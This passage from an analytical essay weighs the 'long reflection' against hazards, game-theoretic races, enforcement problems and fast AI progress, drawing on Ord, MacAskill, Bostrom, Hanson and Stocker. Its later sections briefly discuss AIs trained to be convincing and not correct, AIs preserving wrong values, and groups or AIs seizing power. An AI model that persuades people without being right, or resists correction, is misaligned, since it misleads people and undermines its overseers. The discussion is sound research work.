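A good choice has a value of 1, and a bad choice or a catastrophe has a value of 0. If *h* is the yearly excess hazard, the expected value of waiting *T* years is

V(T) = p(T) × exp(−hT).

This is highest when p′/p = h, where p′ is the yearly increase in p. People should keep reflecting as long as their chance of choosing well grows by a larger percentage each year than the excess hazard takes away. In the first year, the chance grows by 0.4%, from 0.1 to 0.1004, while an excess hazard of 0.1% per century takes away only about 0.001%, so it is worth continuing. After about 4,400 years, the chance has reached 0.495 and is growing by only 0.001% a year, so people should stop.

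| Excess hazard per century | Best wait | Expected value of the best wait | Expected value of waiting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,400 years | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 2,200 years | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| One in six | 210 years | 0.12 | Practically zero |

Acting at once has an expected value of 0.1 in every row. In the first row, waiting more than twice as long as is best loses very little, so a secure society wouldn't need to know exactly when to stop waiting. In the last row, even the best wait is only slightly better than acting now, so people in that position should reduce the hazard first. If they spent a century reducing it from one in six to 0.1% and only then began to reflect, the expected value would be five sixths of 0.47, or about 0.39. This supports Ord's view that security should come before reflection. If the excess hazard were above about a third per century and nobody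 could reduce it, there would be no reason to wait.

The loss of galaxies barely changes these results. It removes one part in 5 billion each year, about 50,000 times less than the loss from an excess hazard of 0.1% per century. If delay had no other downside, the best wait would be about 15,000 years.

The speed of moral progress makes a much bigger difference. If people learned ten times as fast, the best wait in the first row would fall from 4,400 years to about 670. A preference for earlier benefits could rule out the whole project. In this model, someone who values everything 1% less for each year it is delayed should act at once, because a year of reflection initially improves the choice by only 0.4%. Most utilitarians reject that kind of discounting for moral goods, so the case for a long reflection is much stronger for them.

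Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Binder's model leads to the same stopping rule for superintelligence, under which people should wait until the yearly percentage improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the background hazard. Bostrom also lets engineers test the system as they work on it, so the best launch date depends on the results. They launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and wait longer if it keeps failing.

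A long reflection could also respond to evidence, such as agreement between groups that reflected separately, but moral views are harder to test than AI systems.

The model assumes that the hazard never changes, that the reflection ends with a single choice, and that an imperfect choice is worth nothing. People could instead take some steps early and delay others. If an imperfect choice still had some value, they would have more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from reflecting, so the best wait would be shorter. The model also gives no weight to the people who live through the wait, and it assumes that reflection never makes anyone's values worse.

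### The people who live through it

Slower medical progress would harm people alive today, unlike the loss of galaxies that drift out of reach. Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence brought treatments that prevented half of these deaths, and researchers without it needed 50 years longer to find them, delaying superintelligence would lead to about 1.5 billion preventable deaths.

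This drawback applies mainly to Ord's version, in which people would hold back superintelligence for a long time. In MacAskill's 2018 version, capable AI is already running the economy and could be helping with medicine. People would mainly be putting off settling other star systems, which most of them would never have visited.

A total utilitarian can accept a delay in which 1.5 billion people die if it makes a good future sufficiently more likely. People with a person-affecting view would reject that trade because they care only about how well things go for those who exist or will exist anyway. To them, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, not because future generations would never be born. Bostrom argued in 2003 that on this view the right policy depends on how long people alive today might live. If none of them could live to benefit from settling space, each person would lose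 about 40 years of life to extinction, which would be terrible but comparable to poverty and disease. If some could, they would have a strong interest in faster technology, and would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

Bostrom's 2026 paper quantifies this choice. It first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. Launching increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If better medicine added only 20 years to each life, the threshold would be 33%.

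The 97% is only a break-even point for the average number of remaining years of life. The same arithmetic would favour a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, which hardly anyone would accept. Most people would also refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this in a later model by giving extra years less value the longer a life already is, which makes the best delay somewhat longer.

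He also considers what happens if engineers can make superintelligence safer over time. The initial risk is p₀, and it falls at a continuous rate r. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400). The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

and people should launch at once if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these delays:

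| Initial risk | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

The longest delays in this table are only about 31 years, and they occur when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If safety improved faster, the wait could end sooner, and if it hardly improved, there would be no reason to wait. A person-affecting view can therefore support a pause to make superintelligence safer, but not a delay of thousands of years, because everyone alive today would probably die before it ended. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until superintelligence was nearly ready, then perhaps pause for a few months or years, because engineers can learn most about safety when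 they have the system itself to study.

The result also depends on whose interests get the most weight. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should therefore usually prefer a shorter delay. Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which a person gains little from living much beyond 70. This view would make the best delay significantly longer, because young people could lose most of a normal life in a failed launch and would gain less from a successful one. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly due to illness and loneliness, which better technology might remove.

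Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. In a reply to readers of the online version, he added that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though it might deserve some seats in a moral parliament. He left the question of what is best for future generations to later work. The paper therefore gives total utilitarians no argument against the long reflection. But it does show that Ord's version would place a heavy burden on people alive now, and anyone who gives them even moderate priority should want something in return.

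Better medicine could be one benefit of delay. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch at about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years today. If a society cured ageing first, far fewer people would die during each later year of reflection.

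In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker objects that the proposal treats whole generations as a means to an end. He quotes Alexander Herzen, a Russian radical who wrote about the failed revolutions of 1848. Herzen asked whether the people of his own time should be like the carved figures that hold up a floor for others to dance on. He thought that an infinitely distant goal was a deception, and that workers should at least get a wage or some pleasure from their work. By Stocker's count, 500 generations would have to give up their own interests during the long reflection for people more remote from them than we are from the builders of the Pyramids.

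People could keep improving medicine and growing richer during a long reflection, and Ord expects them to in most areas. This weakens the objection, which would be very strong if everyone had to live in poverty until the reflection ended. Someone who lived a long, comfortable life in a safe world would already have received Herzen's wage. They would have given up the chance to leave for another star, and perhaps some radical changes to their own body or mind. This is a real restriction, but laws already stop people from doing many things that would endanger others. A patient with a disease that only superintelligence could cure has a much stronger complaint, because general progress would not cure them.

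Stocker suggests that people might accept the wait if they lived long enough to see the end, but notes that the reflection was supposed to decide whether to extend life that far. Treatments that people can stop taking wouldn't have to wait. But curing ageing would not be enough for most people to see the end. At Bostrom's assumed death rate, which gives an average lifespan of 1,400 years, only about one person in 1,300 would live for another 10,000. For half of them to live that long, the average would have to exceed 14,000 years, which would also require accidents and violence to become about ten times rarer.

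### Values that get worse

The stopping model assumed that people's chance of choosing well could only rise, but it could also fall if a cruel ideology took over permanently. In the model, this would be as bad as extinction if the people affected would never choose well. If such a takeover had a 0.9% chance of happening each century, on top of an excess hazard of 0.1%, the best wait would fall from 4,400 years to about 2,200, and its expected value from 0.47 to 0.37.

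The risk of bad values, like the risk of catastrophe, is a reason against waiting only if waiting increases it. Values can also change after people leave for the stars. Ord notes that a civilisation's values might drift so far over billions of years that something very different takes its place, for better or worse. If settlers left early and their values deteriorated, people on Earth could do little about it, whereas during a long reflection everyone would still be close enough to argue.

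Larks fears that a long delay without growth and competition would make people think less clearly. Bostrom lists ways in which an AI pause could go wrong, and some of them apply to a much longer delay. A recession could lead people to see the world as a fight over fixed resources, which would increase conflict and tribalism. The authorities that enforce the pause could push society towards totalitarianism. Exemptions for national security could move AI research into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less democratic oversight. A reflection that allowed growth would avoid some of these problems, but somebody would still have to enforce the remaining restrictions.

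People might also never end the wait. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to do it a little later. This could happen even if everyone were consistent. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each group might prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group would have its own reasons for delay. Stocker asks why humanity would ever want to stop if it could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project.

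A 5% chance that the restrictions become permanent would reduce the value of the best wait in the model's first row from 0.47 to 0.45. People could lower that chance by making each restriction expire unless they voted to renew it. If a ban on settlement lasted 100,000 years too long, they would lose only about 0.002% of the reachable galaxies, so they would have plenty of time to correct the mistake, but after that long nobody might want to leave.

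## Whether the world could reach and keep such a state

The argument for waiting assumes that humanity could wait if it decided to. Critics doubt this because people might have to take some of the steps that a long reflection is meant to judge just to become safe enough to begin one. Even if the reflection began, anyone who expected to gain by settling the stars first would have a reason not to wait.

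### The ordering problem

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker argues that the plan works only if people can remove existential risk without making decisions that might condemn them to a terrible future. He tests this on nuclear war, because people understand the technology fairly well and the danger comes mainly from politics. Stocker thinks eliminating the danger would take a radically different political order, perhaps a world government or one dominant country with a monopoly on nuclear power. But whether to create such an order is the kind of question a long reflection should settle first.

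People might later regret such a step, as they now regret some of the environmental damage from industrialisation. Stocker thinks that damage may be fixable, but he doubts that people could undo certain political reforms or fundamental changes to human beings.

Ord's standard of safety is less demanding than the one Stocker attacks. MacAskill spoke in 2018 of reducing the risk to "basically zero", but in a passage quoted in *What is existential security*, Ord calls zero an impossible target and warns that aiming for it could backfire. He would rather set a strict budget of risk for humanity's whole future. He also does not want a single world state, which he thinks could increase existential risk through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values. In *The Precipice*, he guesses that humanity would do better with the bare minimum of binding international constraints needed to stop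 people in one or two countries from endangering everyone.

Reducing nuclear risk enough for a long reflection, and keeping it low, looks possible. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 this century. At that rate, the total risk over 10,000 years would be nearly 10%, so the rate would have to fall. Governments have already cut the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 without a world government. Suppose a treaty with inspections went much further and removed nine tenths of the risk while in force. Even if it lapsed 10% of the time, the risk would average about 0.02% per century, or 2% over 10,000 years. The treaty therefore wouldn't have to be permanent, and people could repeal it if it turned out to be a mistake.

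Nuclear weapons are a fairly easy case, though, because few countries have them and the factories are hard to hide. If a dozen people could build a virus capable of ending civilisation, constraining one or two governments wouldn't be enough. Inspectors would need access to every laboratory in the world, and an authority with that much reach might be hard to remove. The ordering problem therefore gets worse as destructive technology gets cheaper.

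Ord conceded in 2026 that "first remove the traps, then reflect" is a simplification. If the two phases can overlap, people could think hard about a world inspectorate before they create one, and give it powers that expire. But they would be thinking while still in danger. At Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe per century, a 20-year debate carries a risk of about 3.6%. That may be acceptable once, for a decision about world government, but people couldn't spend centuries on each such decision.

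### A race between two powers

Stocker also doubts that a long reflection would last. A group might believe that the reward for exploring the galaxy first outweighs the benefit of waiting. It would then be selfishly rational for that group to stop waiting, just as it may have been rational for the Allies to build nuclear weapons before the Axis powers could.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a similar choice about superintelligence, one of the steps Ord would delay. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses can still win later, safely. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both sides equally. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the model, losing without one is worth 0.

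The table applies their formulas to two evenly matched states. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Both pause | One races, one pauses | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 each | 0.57 for the racer, 0.06 for the other | 0.28 each | Both race |
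| 3 | 0.50 each | 0.33 for the racer, −0.19 for the other | −0.03 each | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 each | −0.53 for the racer, −1.04 for the other | −1.08 each | Both pause |

When the harm from a catastrophe is 1, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both paused. When the harm is 3, each does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on trust. When the harm is 10, each does best by pausing, even if the other races.

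When one state is ahead, the laggard may also have a reason to exploit the leader's caution. Suppose a catastrophe carries a penalty of 3 and the leader would win 90% of the time if both paused. The leader does best by pausing, but the laggard can raise its expected payoff from 0.10 to 0.13 by racing.

In some races, the competitors would not be better off even if they all held back. In the game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 points each. Two who always choose the unsafe option each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Mutual restraint is therefore better only if the risk of ruin is above about 13%. Players who think the risk is lower have no shared interest in holding back.

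### Whether expected defection makes collapse certain

Stocker goes further, claiming that if everyone knew it was selfishly rational to break the wait, everyone would also know that the wait had no chance of being completed. The more likely someone is to break it, the less the others can expect to gain by waiting, which makes breaking it even more attractive.

This is right in the first row of the table, where racing is always the better choice. In the second row, pausing is better for a state if it thinks its rival is less than about 52% likely to race, so fear is self-reinforcing only if it starts above that level. In the third row, the states' expectations don't matter.

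The states in the table also choose only once, but rivals in a long reflection could watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. The firms can agree to go no faster than safety research, and each can threaten to race forever if the other breaks the agreement. The threat works only if both prefer permanent restraint to a permanent race and each would notice cheating before the cheater got too far ahead.

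In an example using their formulas, developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 10% a year and lowers its rival's by 5%. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and the firms discount future profits by 15% a year. If being ahead of safety research carries a risk of disaster below 2.5% a year, restraint always fails. At 3%, restraint can hold only if each firm would discover cheating within about 1.8 years, and at 4%, within about seven years. At 5% or more, it can hold however long detection takes. But racing also remains a stable outcome in all these cases, so the threat makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

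Stocker's conclusion that collapse is certain therefore holds only if whoever moves first gains a large advantage and either detection is slow or punishment is weak. Better inspection would help prevent collapse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses agreements on AI that rely on verification. A country could abandon such an agreement suddenly, but its rivals could then respond at once, so it would gain less by going first.

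Star settlement is harder to police in this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a first mover could begin settling space before anyone could intercept it, because nothing travels faster than light. Inspectors would therefore have to find the probe before launch. A one-kilogram probe moving at half the speed of light carries about as much energy as humanity now uses in 12 minutes, so a much richer civilisation might not notice the power being diverted. Other countries could punish the people who sent it, but only if those people stayed behind and cared what happened to them.

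More fundamentally, both models rely on the players' fear of a catastrophe that would hurt them too. That fear could hold back a race to superintelligence for as long as superintelligence remained dangerous. But a long reflection is also meant to prevent moral errors, and a ruler who is sure their values are right doesn't expect to make one. Such a ruler may see settling the stars early as a large gain with almost no risk.

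A share of the prize may give such people a better reason to wait than fear does. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, when the loser of a safe race gets at least 62% as much as the winner, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses, even if a catastrophe is no worse than getting nothing. With billions of galaxies within reach, countries might be able to agree on shares that large before anyone leaves.

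Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop people from acting in their own interest, which would bring back the ordering problem. That claim seems too strong if the wait depends on a few large states, since inspections and threats might be enough to restrain them. It is more plausible if any wealthy group could secretly launch a probe.

### Hanson's objection to stopping change

Robin Hanson attacked the proposal more broadly in 2021. He argues that many small local choices push in the same direction and can add up within a few decades to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be enormously expensive. For example, people bought cars and builders put homes farther from shops until whole cities depended on cars, though nobody had decided that they should. In most of those cities, this would now be very expensive to reverse.

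Hanson says irreversible change of this kind is common, so to prevent it for centuries, some authority would have to control ordinary choices all over the world. This would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war, asteroids or pandemics. Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

Hanson also expects people living under the restrictions to get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many to come to see it as ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and the regime might last forever. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think more about especially important decisions. But he considers a general halt lasting many centuries inconsistent with anything like the world we know.

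A long reflection need not supervise ordinary life. In his reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord called that idea a straw man, because he and MacAskill would delay only radical steps. In Ord's version, people could keep building cities around cars or stop doing so. Most of Hanson's picture of a static world therefore fails too.

But his point about small choices still holds. Ord's test is whether a particular action could lock in much of the future, and sometimes no single action does. Officials might let AI systems draft a few regulations, then most of them, and then settle disputes about what the regulations mean. Each step would be modest, but after 50 years perhaps nobody could run the government without the AIs. Under a ban on radical steps, somebody would also have to watch for gradual routes to the same result.

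General progress would also make a narrow ban harder to enforce. If the price of computation kept falling sixfold per decade for 50 years, an AI project that costs $10 billion today would cost about $1.3 million. Inspectors might have to watch only a handful of companies at first, but they would later have to watch anyone who could spend that much. So allowing most technology to advance, as Ord wants, may be incompatible with keeping enforcement light for thousands of years. Enforcement could stay light only if defences improved as quickly as the banned technology got cheaper, or if people also slowed progress in computing.

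Hanson's worry about permanence applies to narrow bans too. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, the German government ordered the country's oldest nuclear reactors to shut down for three months. They never reopened, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. A later government could still build new ones, but the case shows how a temporary restriction can become the norm.

### When competition decides

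Hanson's argument leaves open what would shape the future if nobody restrained it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses a possible "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad.

Assadi's historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farmers therefore had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory with hunter-gatherers, who had to move, take up farming or die. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases, so most people would probably have rejected the change if they had been able to choose for everyone.

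Competition could shape the distant future in the same way. Digital minds that enjoyed work more, or feared failure more, might get most of the jobs and copy themselves the most, until the minds running the economy had very different goals from the people who built the first ones. In space, settlers who spent some of their resources on art or friendship might lose out to those who spent everything on reproducing.

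People today seem to have escaped much of this pressure. They have far more wealth than they need to survive, and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out every inefficient custom. Assadi warns that this may not last. If growth and invention reach their limits, populations could grow until people were poor again, and competition would have plenty of time to eliminate anything that put a group at a disadvantage.

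According to Assadi, three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate states could coordinate to ban them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors. Before large ships, for example, the sea protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands from farmers.

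If avoiding an evolutionary future requires at least one of these three, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that none of them appears. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of appearing, given that the ones before it haven't, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get it down to 1%, they would need to give each about a 78% chance. These figures leave out extinction and AI takeover, which could happen first.

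A long reflection needs similar conditions, because its members have to refuse gains that others might take. A defensive advantage would only partly help them. A country that could not be conquered could safely go on reflecting while its neighbours settled the galaxy, but they would have taken the best stars by the time it finished.

Coordination without a world government avoids some dangers, but rivals often can't prove their strength without weakening themselves, and can't commit to keeping a promise. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would win a war 60% of the time. They could avoid fighting by dividing the disputed territory 60–40, but the stronger country might use its new land to demand more. Future technology might help, such as robots that both sides build to enforce a treaty. A 2015 programming contest gives some reason for caution. Entrants had to write software for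 nuclear inspections that looked trustworthy but wasn't, and the winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

World government would solve enforcement, but Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its subjects would have no other country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi suggests that coordination between states may be more promising. This is close to Ord's preference for minimal constraints and has the same weakness, which is that no such agreement has lasted anywhere near 10,000 years.

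### Where restraint has held

The ban on mining in Antarctica is one of the closest parallels to delaying space settlement. Several countries claim parts of the continent. In 1988 negotiators finished a convention that would have allowed regulated mining there, but Australia and France refused to join it. In 1991 the countries that run the Antarctic Treaty system agreed instead to ban all mining, except for scientific research, and the ban took effect in 1998. From 2048, any voting country can call a conference to review the ban, but it can't be lifted unless binding rules on mining replace it.

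The ban on mining in Antarctica is a good model for a ban that continues by default but that people can reopen. It has held partly because the countries have a right to inspect one another's bases, and a mine would be hard to hide. But no country has had to give up much, because mining under kilometres of ice would be very expensive and companies can find the same minerals elsewhere. The ban is also less than 30 years old. It would be properly tested only if Antarctic minerals became valuable enough to fight over, as the resources of other star systems might be.

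The norm against heritable gene editing was tested sooner. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments a specific crime.

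The norm failed to stop him because a small team could do the work in secret. A few outside scientists knew of his plans and told him privately that they disapproved, but they didn't alert the authorities or the public. The norm survived because most scientists still supported it and the state could punish him. The breach also committed humanity to very little, since three children can't change the human gene pool much. A long reflection might not recover from a breach, because if one group launched a probe that could build settlements and copies of itself, imprisoning the group wouldn't bring the probe back.

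The best examples of restraint that has lasted for centuries are much smaller. Assadi cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on farmers in Switzerland and Japan, who have avoided overusing common land for centuries without relying on the state. Ostrom also studied fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who developed a similar system in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, and drew lots for where each boat would start. Each boat then moved one spot along every day. The fishers enforced the system themselves, and anyone who cheated would have had to take a spot that was someone else's by right that day.

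These arrangements resemble a long reflection in length, but the villagers kept using their land and water, and those who held back benefited from healthier pastures and fisheries within their own lifetimes. In a long reflection, the main benefits would go to people born thousands of years later. A proposal for environmental treaties that Assadi mentions could narrow this gap. Countries would deposit large sums and lose them if they broke the agreement. If such a fund also paid its investment returns each year to every country still waiting, governments would have a reason to continue that didn't depend on their concern for the distant future.

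## Whether fast AI progress leaves time for reflection

With fast AI progress, the choices that a long reflection is meant to postpone may arrive within years, before humanity is safe enough to begin reflecting. By comparison, after the failed Antarctic mining convention of 1988, diplomats needed ten years to bring a mining ban into force. No company was about to start mining there, so the delay did no harm.

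### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They reason that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI's can grow about 25-fold. Each year, AI developers get about ten times as much work from the same computing power and have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run their systems on. Once AI does as much research as all human scientists, total research effort will grow at close to the AI rate.

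Extra research effort has diminishing returns because researchers make the easy discoveries first and duplicate one another's work. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year, or about 10-million-fold over the decade. Drug trials and expensive physics experiments would slow some fields, but mathematics, computer science and fields that can rely on simulations could still advance quickly.

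"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates very fast AI progress by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Human thinking doesn't speed up with technology, so the decade would resemble an ordinary century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

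Moral debate is slow. British campaigners founded a society against the slave trade in 1787, but Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807. If technology advanced ten times faster than usual, a 20-year debate would span what would normally be 200 years of technological change. In that time, governments and companies might settle who owns the resources of the solar system, what rights digital minds have, and whom automated armies obey. Ord's plan also puts existential security before reflection, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to raise the yearly risk of catastrophe significantly for many years.

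MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive within three to five years. Some forecasts have since moved much earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the main new evidence, a November 2026 report by the research group METR. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving on well-specified tests about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is.

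Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded that the intelligence explosion now seemed likely to happen in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than even chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by then. He thinks some people are overreacting, but that any plan that needs more time than this is a bad one.

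A doubling of speed at one company is far less than a tenfold acceleration of all technology. But the timing problem remains even if an intelligence explosion comes in 2050 rather than 2027. Ord's shortest figure for the long reflection is centuries, so a reflection that began today would be far from finished by then.

### Delaying superintelligence or reflecting after it

Ord and Dai would delay superintelligence, and Ord would have people use narrower tools in the meantime. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argues that flawed people would be a poor standard for a powerful AI's goals, so even an AI that faithfully served them would be dangerous.

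People would accept a long delay more easily if they could see what they would have in the meantime. One of Dai's readers suggested that supporters of a pause describe a level of technology at which the world would be comfortable stopping. For example, people might keep the AI of 2031 and use it to cure cancer and raise the whole world to an American middle-class standard of living, while governments restricted anything more advanced.

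MacAskill has focused on keeping as many options as possible open through the transition to superintelligence. Under this approach, people would prepare now for the decisions that will come early and postpone others until AI can help. For instance, he and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for a time. Society could then use superintelligence to deliberate about how to govern settlement before it began.

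The main objection to Ord and Dai's strategy is that the world probably won't follow it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that companies might make AI far more capable through better software alone, which is hard to regulate. A country that broke an agreement might also overtake its rivals before they noticed. If campaigners put all their effort into securing a delay and failed, the world would enter the intelligence explosion unprepared.

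Ord and Dai's side can reply that MacAskill's strategy requires options to stay open through the period most likely to close them. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede much of this. They think a group of people could use AI to seize power before AIs could seize it for themselves, because AIs working for the group would start with willing human helpers who already had some power. Nobody could then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance, because the people who had seized power would control that system. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

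Much of this disagreement is about whether a long delay is possible. Suppose the future is worth 0.8 if a delay succeeds, 0.4 if people prepare for the transition instead, and 0.3 if they attempt a delay and fail, because they neglected to prepare. Attempting a delay is then better only if its chance of success is above 20%. But if campaigning for a delay did not reduce preparation, a failed attempt would also be worth 0.4, and even a small chance of success would justify trying.

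Many measures would help with both strategies, such as better inspection of data centres. Others would help one but hinder the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting the intelligence explosion earlier might help. If researchers found better algorithms now, there would be fewer left for AI to find all at once, so the peak rate of change might be lower. MacAskill also considers speeding up AI development in democracies so that autocracies don't come to dominate the world. Both measures would reduce the time that Ord and Dai want to preserve, and would be very harmful if a long delay turned out to be possible.

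### What AI could speed up

At first sight, moral philosophy seems like a subject that AI could transform. Philosophers need no laboratories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that people can advance by reasoning alone. An AI could work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes.

In population ethics, for example, an AI could work out what every known theory implies for millions of possible settlements, invent new theories, and prove which attractive conditions can't all hold together. A computer can check such a proof, but people would still have to decide which condition to give up, and there is no agreed way to check that decision.

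| Part of moral inquiry | What more computation could do |
|---|---|
| Finding arguments, contradictions and proofs | Speed it up greatly |
| Predicting how a policy or settlement would turn out | Speed it up greatly where simulations are reliable |
| Choosing between intuitions that conflict | Supply more arguments, but no agreed test of the answer |
| Learning what an unfamiliar way of life is like | Little, unless people can live through simulations faster |
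| Seeing whether people born later still accept a conclusion | Predict it, but not observe it sooner |
| Winning public consent | Help people understand, but not reflect for them |

Experience matters because people are often wrong about what they will value. One of Dai's readers gives the example of a student who is sure they want to be a doctor, trains for ten years, and hates the job within a month. A civilisation could similarly regret filling the universe with one kind of happy experience because nobody could imagine objecting to more happiness. The reader suggests moving forward a little, seeing what happens, and then deliberating about the next step.

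The parts of the reflection that AI doesn't speed up limit how much time it can save. A 1,000-year reflection might consist of 900 years of research and 100 years in which people absorb the results, try them out and argue about them. If AI did the research 1,000 times faster, the reflection would still take about 101 years. Even infinitely fast AI would save less than one more year. The few years that *For A Deep Reflection* allows are therefore enough only if the human part is very short or people hand most of it over to AI.

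### Who judges the arguments

MacAskill's 2018 plan, in which AIs supply moral arguments and humans judge them, works only if people can tell good arguments from bad ones. That will be hard if they have to rely on summaries, especially AI-written ones.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a more recent paper from Forethought, considers letting AI do some of the judging. In its example, Ava cares much more than Ben about having resources if moral realism is true. They agree that Ben will pay Ava if an AI concludes that realism is roughly right, and Ava will pay Ben if it concludes the opposite. They choose the model and the wording of the question in advance, and require the model to pass tests of fairness and rigour. The deal is void if the model reaches no verdict.

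Ava and Ben are risking only their own money, so a wrong verdict would do limited harm. A civilisation that used the same method to decide how to settle the galaxy would risk much more. It could reduce the risk by asking several models that different developers had trained in different ways, but agreement between them would be weak evidence if they had all been trained on the same books.

Dai has worried since 2019 that AIs might be less competent at philosophy than at other subjects. Developers can train an AI to do mathematics by rewarding it for proofs that a computer has checked, but in philosophy they can usually reward only answers that someone finds convincing, which may teach the AI to be convincing. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that an AI with a long record of accurate forecasts and correct mathematics could earn people's trust on questions that are harder to check. But an AI that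 does well on checkable questions may not be as good at ethics.

MacAskill would like developers to build AIs that are morally uncertain and want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. He argues that a good method of moral reasoning is easier to aim at than a good set of values, because an AI with a slightly wrong method may correct it, while an AI with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them. But he doubts that companies will do this, since they want products that give predictable answers and avoid controversy. An AI that revised its own moral views would also be harder to control.

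MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, because officials will distrust it, have no time to learn how to use it, or face rules against it. Dai has the opposite fear, that people will put too much faith in AIs that sincerely try to help them think. Both could be right, since a government might ignore good advice about a treaty while millions of its citizens get their moral views from a chatbot.

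### Advisers that steer the result

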